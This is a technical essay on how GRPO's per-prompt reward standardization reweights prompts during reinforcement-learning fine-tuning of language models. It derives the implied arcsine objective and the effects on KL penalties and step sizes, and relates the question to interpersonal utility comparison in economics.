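# What per-prompt reward standardization assumes about comparing values across situations

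## How group-based fine-tuning turns rewards into updates

Some reinforcement learning methods for fine-tuning language models use per-prompt reward standardization. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program, a person or another model scores the answers. The training code then rescales the scores so that, within each prompt, they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The rescaled scores determine which answers become more likely. Because each prompt is rescaled separately, the rescaling also determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued over how to compare one person's gain with someone else's loss, which is a problem of the same form.

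The step is part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a fairly small model to solve mathematics problems. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call GRPO the de facto standard for training language models to reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes division by the standard deviation as part of standard GRPO but leaves it out of its own methods.

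### Models, rewards and advantages

A language model can be treated as a rule that takes a prompt and gives a probability to every possible response, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) define it in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number a response receives. In mathematics it is often binary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 1 to a response with the correct final answer and 0 to any other. Writing or advice needs a finer scale. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had a language model judge whether each response met a list of criteria written for that prompt, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and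 0 for no, and give it an overall mark out of ten. Small programs checked any hard constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit. The reward was a weighted average of these parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward like this, which can take many values, is called dense.

In one training step the model produces a group of $G$ responses to each prompt in a batch; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The aim is to raise the average reward the model can expect over all prompts,

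$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} J_x(\theta),\qquad J_x(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

To find which small change in $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest, one takes the gradient. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient for one prompt is an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla J_x=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

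The policy gradient method finds the parameter change that would make each response more probable, multiplies that change by the response's reward, and averages the results. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that many training methods share this form and differ largely in the multiplier. When a model learns by imitating good examples, the multiplier is always 1. In GRPO it is the advantage, a number computed from the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Implementations also cap how far a single update can move the model, and some add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

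### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ to one prompt, GRPO sets the advantage of response $i$ to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on a prompt, is an old technique for ensuring that only better-than-usual responses gain probability. Without a baseline, if two responses scored 0.9 and 1.0, the update would raise the probability of whichever one the model happened to produce. Earlier practice relied on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a separate network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* replaced that network with the group's average reward, which saved memory and computation.

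A baseline cuts noise and leaves the expected direction of the update alone. The reason is short. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so for any constant $b$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The group's mean is not quite a constant, because it includes the reward of the response being evaluated. Liu and colleagues handle this with an identity that also appears in the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024): $r_i$ minus the group mean equals $\frac{G-1}{G}$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean reward of the *other* responses. Those other rewards do not depend on response $i$, so the argument above applies to them. The factor $\frac{G-1}{G}$, which is 63/64 for a group of 64, shrinks the update by the same proportion for every prompt,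 and a slightly larger step size cancels it.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, $\sigma_x$, changes how much each prompt counts. Ge and colleagues work out the expected update in the idealized case where the group's mean and standard deviation are exact, and find that each prompt contributes $\nabla J_x/\sigma_x$, where $\nabla J_x$ is its ordinary gradient. Each prompt's gradient keeps its direction but gains a weight of $1/\sigma_x$ that was not in the original objective, so the sum across prompts can point in a different direction. For binary rewards the weights have an exact form, from which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the different objective that GRPO in effect maximizes.

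Liu and colleagues concluded that the division should be removed. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean without rescaling, so it is a case of mean-centring only. They also note that reinforcement learning commonly normalized advantages before GRPO, but usually across the entire batch. That older practice is common scaling, which divides every prompt's centred rewards by the same number and so preserves their relative sizes.

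### Two groups with the same advantages

Suppose two prompts have three responses each. The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 for one (the wide prompt) and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 for the other (the narrow prompt).

| | Wide prompt | Narrow prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Spread | 0.408 | 0.041 |
| Mean-centring only | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| Common scaling over these six rewards | −1.72, 0, 1.72 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 |
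| Per-prompt standardization | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The reward gap between the worst and best responses is ten times as large on the wide prompt. Mean-centring and common scaling keep that ratio, while per-prompt standardization removes it. With only two responses per prompt, standardization turns any two unequal rewards into −1 and +1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that this leaves only the sign of the difference.

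Whether this destroys information depends on where the tenfold ratio came from. Suppose the wide prompt asks about a drug dose, where the worst response could injure someone, and the narrow prompt asks for a thank-you note, where three decent drafts hardly differ. Then the ratio reflects the stakes, meaning how much it matters which response the prompt receives. But the same six numbers could arise because the grader cautiously marks every thank-you note near the middle of the scale and uses the full scale for anything with a checkable answer. In that case, the ratio reflects only how the grader uses the scale.

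Practitioners usually standardize because they think raw rewards are hard to compare across prompts. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), an applied paper on a model for catalytic materials, justifies the step by the "weak comparability across different prompts" of raw rewards. *DeepSeekMath* says that group-relative advantages suit reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

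*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies a real case close to the invented one, in which language models recommend items and the reward is the share of surveyed people who named the item. If one response in a group of eight hits an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other seven hit nothing, the rewards are 1/40 and seven zeros. Standardization turns the 1/40 into an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. The paper treats this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well under the same scaling. With binary rewards, the problem is much more limited. The paper calculates that per-prompt scaling in groups of eight then stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

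### Gains without a common unit

Economists faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model. A utility function represents a person's preferences with numbers. Under the usual axioms for choice under risk, those numbers lie on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If $u$ represents Alice's preferences, so does $a+bu$ for any $a$ and any positive $b$. So, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, the utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

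Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare concert ticket. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, one has to compare gains between friends. He writes that a sum of utilities makes sense only in common units, while differing zero points do no harm because they cancel when one compares two options. His theorem on why social value should be a weighted sum of utilities does not determine the weights. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the economist Lionel Robbins, who rejected such comparisons: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List himself holds that empirical evidence does not settle the comparison, but that a normative judgement, or a fixed link between utility and something observable, can.

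List also sets out which comparisons stay meaningful under which rescalings, and the training rules fit his scheme closely. The ratio of one person's gain to another's is meaningful if everyone shares one unit, even if each person has their own zero. Mean-centring and common scaling treat rewards this way. The ratio becomes meaningless if each person may also have their own unit. GRPO fits this second assumption, because multiplying all the rewards on one prompt by ten, or adding three to them, leaves its advantages unchanged. But GRPO still adds advantages across prompts, which requires a common unit, so it treats one standard deviation of each group's rewards as that unit.

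In this comparison, prompts correspond to the people whose gains are added up, and responses correspond to the options. Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is right and want to weigh the theories' verdicts together. In that case, prompts correspond to theories.

Prompts are only partly analogous to people in a society or rival moral theories, which evaluate one shared set of options, whereas each prompt has its own responses. Strictly, the options that prompts share are whole models, each of which sets the response probabilities on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum also note that a developer who trades one prompt against another is pursuing their own preference, not aggregating the preferences of different people. Arguments about fairness between people therefore do not automatically apply, since a prompt has no interests and is not wronged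 by a low weight. Another difference is that GRPO measures the spread of rewards on the responses the current model happens to produce, so the spread changes as the model learns.

### Why the weights matter at all

If a model had a separate set of parameters for each prompt, like a table with one row per prompt, doubling the weight on a row would make that row learn faster but wouldn't change the best response it ends at. Reinforcement learning researchers established this for "states", the situations in which an agent acts. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2012), the weighting of states is irrelevant for such tables and becomes relevant as the representation grows less local. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) proves more generally that if some setting of the parameters leaves no room for local improvement in any state, training can settle there under any weighting.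 Where no such setting exists, the weights determine how limited capacity is shared among states, according to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021).

Unlike a table, a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps one prompt can hurt another. For example, a small parameter change might move half a percentage point of probability from the best response to the worst on the wide prompt, and a full point from the worst to the best on the narrow one. In raw reward, the wide prompt loses 0.005 and the narrow prompt gains 0.001, so the change is bad overall. Dividing each figure by its prompt's spread turns these into a loss of about 0.012 and a gain of about 0.024. Per-prompt standardization therefore makes the change look good, and training moves in the opposite direction from the one raw reward would favor.

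Some evidence suggests that real prompts conflict like this. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is limited evidence about GRPO, because the experiment used DPO and a higher loss does not necessarily mean a worse response. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) similarly reports that, in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, learning to solve some problems lowered the model's confidence in correct solutions to others. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) formally defines the phenomenon by comparing the gradients of different prompts, which show whether a step that improves one tends to improve or worsen another.

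Other measurements suggest that direct conflict between prompts is uncommon. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal, so a small update for one prompt barely affects another, though the coupling grew late in training. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found the same near-orthogonality between mathematics and question answering. Performance in mathematics still dropped later, which the paper's analysis attributes to interference in particular parts of the network.

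Prompts share a limited amount of training even when they never conflict. Runs stop long before the model has learned the best response to every prompt (Weng and colleagues trained for about 800 steps), so a weight that only changes the speed of learning still changes the final model. A penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, because it amounts to a limit on how much the model can change in total, and progress on one prompt leaves less room for progress on the others.

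## How dividing by the spread reweights prompts

When prompts compete for a limited amount of training, the reward function determines which improvements win. Some changes to a reward function leave all of these contests as they were, and Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly which ones. They score a model $\pi$ by its total expected reward over all prompts,

$$u(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

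Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ then rank all possible models in the same order if and only if there is a positive number $a$, and a number $b(x)$ for each prompt, such that

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

The shift $b(x)$ may differ from prompt to prompt, but the scale $a$ has to be the same for all of them.

### Why the scale must be shared

One half of the proof is short. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so adding $b(x)$ to every reward on that prompt raises every model's score by the same amount. Multiplying all rewards by $a$ scales every score by the same factor, so neither operation changes the order of the models.

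For the other half, suppose the two reward functions do rank all models alike. Then the first score is some increasing function of the second, $u_1=f(u_2)$. Now take two models and toss a weighted coin on each query to decide which of them answers. The score of this mixture is the weighted average of the two models' scores, whichever reward function one uses, because $u$ is linear in the response probabilities. So $f$ must turn weighted averages into weighted averages, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines. Hence $u_1=a\,u_2+c$, or

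$$\sum_{x}\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r_1(x,y)-a\,r_2(x,y)\big]=c\qquad\text{for every model }\pi.$$

If only the model's response to a single prompt changes, this sum must stay at $c$. The bracket can therefore depend only on the prompt, and its value is $b(x)$.

The theorem allows subtracting a group's mean, which is a shift, and dividing every prompt's rewards by one batch-wide number, which is a change of scale. It doesn't allow dividing each prompt's rewards by that prompt's own spread unless all the spreads are equal. When they differ, this division reverses the ranking of some pair of models. One example is the parameter change described earlier, which did worse in raw reward but better after division.

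Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless only when each response's reward depends on that response alone. Rewards for correctness meet this condition, but some developers add a bonus for differing from the other responses in the group, which makes each reward depend on the other responses too. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that subtracting the mean then changes the objective. A bonus based on pairwise differences keeps only 3/7 of its proper weight in groups of eight and has no effect in groups of two.

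The theorem applies to fixed reward functions, but GRPO recomputes the spread at every step. At any one step, the expected update is the ordinary gradient for the reward $r(x,y)/\sigma_x$, with $\sigma_x$ frozen at its current value. Because $\sigma_x$ changes slightly between steps, the updates optimize a single objective only for some kinds of reward, including binary rewards.

### One update, written out

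Take a group of $G$ responses with binary rewards, of which $k$ are correct, where $k$ is neither 0 nor $G$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the spread is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The gradient $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the parameter change that makes response $i$ more probable. Its average is $\bar s_+$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ over the incorrect ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that GRPO's update for the prompt is exactly $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$ when the responses come from the current model and there is no clipping or penalty.

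The proof takes a few lines. Each correct response has advantage $(1-k/G)/\sigma=(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each incorrect one has advantage $-k/(G\sigma)$. The update is the group's average of advantage times $s_i$. Correct responses make up a share $k/G$ of the group, so $\bar s_+$ enters that average with the coefficient

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}=\sigma,$$

because $k(G-k)/G^2$ is $\sigma^2$. Incorrect responses make up the remaining share $(G-k)/G$, and the same arithmetic gives $\bar s_-$ the coefficient $-\sigma$.

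GRPO's whole update is therefore multiplied by $\sigma$, the same number GRPO divides by. Without the division, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, $\sigma=0.5$ if half the responses are correct and $\sigma\approx0.33$ if only one is. GRPO's multiplier is thus about a third smaller for the group with one correct response. With mean-centring alone, it is more than half smaller, falling from 0.25 to 0.11.

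The formula predates this proof. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives it for expected values, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) states the same identity in terms of a group's observed success rate. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) finds the same factor in the version of GRPO that caps the size of each update.

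Within a group, the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage per response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) shows that a correct response has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. These are $+3$ and $-0.33$ on a prompt the model solves one time in ten, and $+0.33$ and $-3$ on one it solves nine times in ten, so training on the easier prompt consists mostly of discouraging the occasional failure. Mean-centring alone produces the same asymmetry within a prompt, because dividing by the spread multiplies both advantages by the same factor and changes only the balance between prompts.

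### The objective behind the updates

With binary rewards, a prompt's expected reward is simply $p$. Its spread in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since the expected GRPO update is each prompt's ordinary gradient divided by its spread, a prompt contributes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues established this result in October 2025. GRPO in effect does gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while mean-centring alone does gradient ascent on the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) independently derived the same function that month in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

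Both curves rise all the way from $p=0$ to $p=1$, so on a single prompt, increasing either one means answering correctly more often. The choice of curve matters only when a gain on one prompt comes at the expense of another. Davis and Recht see no reason to favour any such transformation over plain $p$. They compare the decision to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, neither of which is best for every task.

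Statisticians have long used the arcsine function for another purpose, to keep the noise in an estimated success rate from depending on the true rate. The variance of an estimate $\hat p$ from $M$ trials is largest when the true rate is one half, but the variance of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}$ is about $1/M$ whatever the true rate is. Distance on the transformed scale therefore measures how easily one could detect a difference between two rates from samples. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 is easier to detect than a rise from 0.50 to 0.55, and it counts for more in GRPO's objective by the same proportion. But this argument gives no reason to think that a rise is more important because it is easier to detect.

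Scaling up all of a prompt's rewards doesn't make the prompt count for more, because dividing by the spread cancels any common factor. At the same success rate $p$, a prompt whose correct answers earn 100 contributes the same $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ to the objective as one whose correct answers earn 1. A developer who wants the first prompt to count for more has to reweight it after the division or sample it more often.

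The arcsine result is also limited to the case where the model takes one step per batch of responses and clipping has no effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues distinguish the arcsine objective from the original GRPO objective, which allows several updates on the same batch.

It also depends on rewards being binary. With a dense reward, two prompts can have the same average reward but different spreads. For example, every response to one prompt might score 0.5, while half the responses to the other score 0 and half score 1. The weight $1/\sigma_x$ is then not a function of the average reward, and $\nabla J_x/\sigma_x$ is in general not the gradient of any function. Each GRPO step therefore improves a total that weights prompts differently, and the whole run need not maximize any fixed quantity.

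### The weight on a gain and the size of an update

Dividing by the spread gives a small gain in $p$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 2, and rises towards both ends, reaching about 4.6 at $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$. The multiplier on the update is instead $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and falls towards both ends.

The two facts fit together because success rates near 0 or 1 are hard to move. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets a prompt's success rate $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The ordinary gradient is therefore $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the spread thus makes up for only part of the signal's weakness on extreme prompts.

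Dividing by the variance would do that. Davis and Recht note that this choice makes the objective close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table compares the three options for large groups. Its rows on update size assume that the contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ has the same length on every prompt, as in the one-parameter example.

| | Mean-centring only | Dividing by the spread | Dividing by the variance |
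|---|---|---|---|
| Objective per prompt | $p$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Weight on a gain in $p$ | 1 | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ |
| Weight at $p=0.05$ relative to $p=0.5$ | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Size of update | $p(1-p)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 1 |
| Size at $p=0.05$ relative to $p=0.5$ | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1 |

Researchers have used the phrase "difficulty bias" for opposite complaints because they confuse the weight with the update size. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, meant that GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight. Li and colleagues mean that it gives them too little, because they look at the multiplier $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both complaints are correct, but they concern different quantities. Liu and colleagues take raw success as the standard, so they count any departure from a weight of 1 as a distortion. Li and colleagues want the model to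 learn as much from a question it solves one time in ten as from one it solves half the time.

To test their view, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the multiplier. Without it, the share of questions the model always solved rose faster, and the share it never solved fell faster. By the table, removing the multiplier is equivalent to dividing by the variance, so their result favours a stronger division than GRPO's, whereas Dr. GRPO removes the division. They also write that Dr. GRPO's multiplier, $p(1-p)$, reduces the imbalance between questions. It does reduce the absolute differences, because all the multipliers are smaller. But relative to the update for a question at $p=0.5$, the update for a question at $p=0.05$ is smaller under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO, and relative size is what matters once the step size is tuned.

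### Averse to inequality below one half, in favour of it above

The arcsine objective sets how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.284 to the objective, as does raising one from 0.8 to 0.9, but raising one from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.201. With mean-centring alone, each of these gains would add 0.1.

The differences grow at the ends of the scale. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.644 to GRPO's objective, exactly as much as raising it on another from 0.2 to 0.5, although the second improvement is three times as large in raw success.

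Welfare economists often use objectives of this form, scoring a society by adding up some function of each person's well-being. If the function is a straight line, only total well-being matters. If it flattens out as well-being rises, a gain to someone badly off counts for more than the same gain to someone well off, and economists call the score inequality-averse. If it steepens, the score favours inequality.

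Applying this vocabulary to GRPO is a derivation from the formula and not a finding of the papers that established the arcsine objective. It rests on the second derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$,

$$\frac{2p-1}{2\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}},$$

which is negative below $p=0.5$ and positive above it. Two prompts at 0.2 each score 1.855 together, while prompts at 0.1 and 0.3 score 1.803, so among hard prompts the objective is higher when success is spread evenly. Among easy prompts the order flips: 0.7 and 0.9 score 4.480, and two prompts at 0.8 score 4.429.

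It is hard to think of a moral or practical principle that justifies this combination. A developer might well want to favour hard prompts. For example, if users can try several times and keep the best answer, what matters is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^K$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the weight on a gain in $p$ is then $K(1-p)^{K-1}$, which falls steadily as $p$ rises. With two attempts, it is 1.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.2 at $p=0.9$. The same paper analyses a practical fix that multiplies GRPO's update by one minus the group's success rate. This changes the weight to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which still emphasizes hard prompts but no longer emphasizes easy ones. According to Davis and Recht, training only on a model's correct answers, equally weighted, has nearly the same effect as maximizing $\log p$, which also gives more weight to the harder of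 any two prompts.

A developer whose system has to be reliable might instead care most about eliminating rare failures. That would justify the high weight near $p=1$ but not the equally high weight near $p=0$.

The curvature also makes the arcsine objective violate the usual axioms for choice under risk. Whitfill and Slocum prove that any preference over models that obeys these axioms has the linear form $\sum\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, and the arcsine objective is not linear in the response probabilities. For example, it gives the same score to a model with success rates of 0.1 and 0.3 on two prompts and a model with 0.3 and 0.1. Under the axioms, tossing a fair coin on each query to choose between them is exactly as good as using either one. But the coin toss produces a success rate of 0.2 on both prompts, which the objective ranks higher. With rates of 0.7 and 0.9 instead, it would rank the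 coin toss lower. So for someone who accepts the axioms, no assignment of fixed stakes to prompts could make GRPO's objective the right one across the whole range of success rates.

### How much weight moves on real problems

How much this matters depends on how many prompts have success rates near 0% or 100%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates this with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%.

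In the paper's calculation, a problem with success rate $p$ receives a share of the total update proportional to $p(1-p)$ under mean-centring and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO. Problems with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the total under mean-centring and 24.7% under GRPO. For medium problems, with rates from 0.4 to 0.6, the share falls from 22.8% under mean-centring to 17.5% under GRPO. These figures are calculated from a fixed set of success rates, not measured on a language model in training, and the calculation treats the contrast between correct and incorrect responses as equally strong on every problem.

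These figures describe very large groups. In small groups the effect is weaker, because a group often contains no contrast to learn from. If every response is correct, or every one is wrong, all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The probability of such a silent group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At a success rate of 0.05, about two thirds of groups of eight have identical rewards and so provide no training signal. Across Big-Math, the formula implies that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gives 43%. With groups of 64, it would still happen 17% of the time. The 11.2% of problems that the model always or never solved provide no signal at any group size, so the very high weight the arcsine formula assigns near $p=0$ cannot help a prompt on which the model never succeeds.

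Groups whose responses all get the same reward contribute nothing under mean-centring either, but in GRPO they also limit how unequal the weights can become. With two or three responses per prompt, all the other groups have the same spread, so dividing by it scales every prompt alike and GRPO matches mean-centring up to the step size. In groups of eight, the average weight on a gain is about 2.5 at $p=0.05$ and 1.9 at $p=0.5$, so a gain on the harder prompt is worth a third more, rather than more than twice as much. By Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, the weight can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ for groups of size $G$, which is 2.6 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64. Most implementations add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, which pushes the objective a little further towards plain $p$.

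A simulation in the Big-Math paper shows the milder shift. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, it follows 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter and a starting success rate from Big-Math. Extreme prompts received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under mean-centring. By the end, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under mean-centring.

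The second comparison is weaker evidence about reweighting than it looks. The spread of binary rewards never exceeds 0.5, so at a given step size, dividing by it at least doubles every update. Some of the gap may therefore come from faster training on all prompts. Each artificial prompt also has its own parameter, so improving on one prompt can't worsen results on another. The simulation can show that hard prompts catch up sooner, but not how much performance a language model would lose elsewhere.

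One method, DAPO, replaces silent groups by sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose responses are all right or all wrong. In the simulation, a version that redrew the responses improved performance on the hardest prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

### Division as a looser penalty

So far the weights have only mattered when prompts compete. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, they also change what training aims for on each prompt taken alone. The usual penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_x$, which measures how far the response probabilities on prompt $x$ have moved from those of the starting model. GRPO divides the rewards by the spread but leaves the penalty as it is. Holding the spread fixed, and leaving out the constant that centring subtracts, the objective for one prompt is

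$$\frac{J_x}{\sigma_x}-\beta D_x=\frac{1}{\sigma_x}\big(J_x-\beta\sigma_x D_x\big).$$

The factor $1/\sigma_x$ in front doesn't affect which response probabilities are best on this prompt. Removing it leaves the raw reward with a penalty of strength $\beta\sigma_x$. Standardizing rewards therefore acts like a separate penalty for each prompt, weaker where the spread is smaller. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) give this interpretation for large groups.

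In the earlier example, rewards run from 0 to 1 on the wide prompt and from 0.45 to 0.55 on the narrow one, with spreads of 0.408 and 0.041. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of $\beta=0.04$ in a popular training library. Dividing by the spread reduces the effective penalties to about 0.016 and 0.0016. For the standard form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one response against another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards. Without division, the odds of the best response against the worst on the narrow prompt grow by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, so the worst response becomes rarer but still appears. With division, the factor is about $e^{61}$ on both prompts, and the worst thank-you note and the worst drug advice both almost disappear. If the grader's preference among the notes was mostly noise, the model has learned that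 noise with near certainty.

These odds are illustrative. Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty in GRPO's code behaves like a divergence with the current and starting models swapped, which changes the exact formula for the best policy. The product $\beta\sigma_x$ plays the same role in that formula.

In practice the spread does not stay fixed. As a model settles on one response, the spread shrinks, which weakens the effective penalty and lets the model settle further. Mroueh describes this for binary rewards by imagining that training solves the penalized problem completely, recomputes the spread, and starts again. Leaving out a small stabilizing constant, the success rate after round $n$ satisfies

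$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's success rate. Without division, the exponent would be $1/\beta$ in every round.

With a strong penalty of $\beta=1$, mean-centring raises the success rate from 5% to 12.5% on one prompt and from 50% to 73% on another. Iterating Mroueh's formula instead raises the first to about 31%, while the second keeps climbing towards 100%. The harder prompt ends up well above its mean-centred result, but the prompt where success was already common moves furthest from the starting model. At $\beta=0.04$ the two rules barely differ for binary rewards, because even without dividing by the spread the exponent is 25, and both push the success rate close to 100%.

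The effect depends on where the code applies the penalty. Yao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) that some implementations subtract the penalty from each response's reward before standardizing. The division then rescales both, and differences in the penalty between responses also affect the spread. They prove that this arrangement no longer optimizes the arcsine objective minus a penalty, and report that training collapsed under it. Their method standardizes only the reward and adds the penalty afterwards, which keeps the penalty looser on prompts with a small spread.

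## The case for standardizing every prompt

Developers have several reasons for dividing by the spread, none of which involves the arcsine objective. Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. Others use it because they don't know how rewards on different tasks compare, or because they want to give more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

### A suitable step size for each prompt

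The gradient of a prompt's expected reward $J_x$ is only accurate at the current parameters. As the parameters move, the slope changes, and curvature measures how quickly. On a sharply curved function a long step can overshoot, while on a nearly flat one a short step wastes time. If the curvature never exceeds $L$ along a step of size $\eta$, the step gains at least

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J_x\|^2-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\|\nabla J_x\|^2.$$

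This guaranteed gain is largest at $\eta=1/L$, so half the curvature allows a step twice as long.

For binary rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of $J_x$ is at most $4X^2\sigma_x^2$, where $X$ measures the size of the features that represent the responses. This limit holds only at a single point, because a long step changes the success rate and therefore the variance. Over the whole region that a GRPO step can reach, they prove a limit of $\frac52X^2\sigma_x$, which is proportional to the spread. Dividing by the spread matches the step size to this second limit, whereas the first alone would suggest dividing by the variance. Without the division, one step size has to be safe for the most sharply curved prompt and is needlessly short for the rest.

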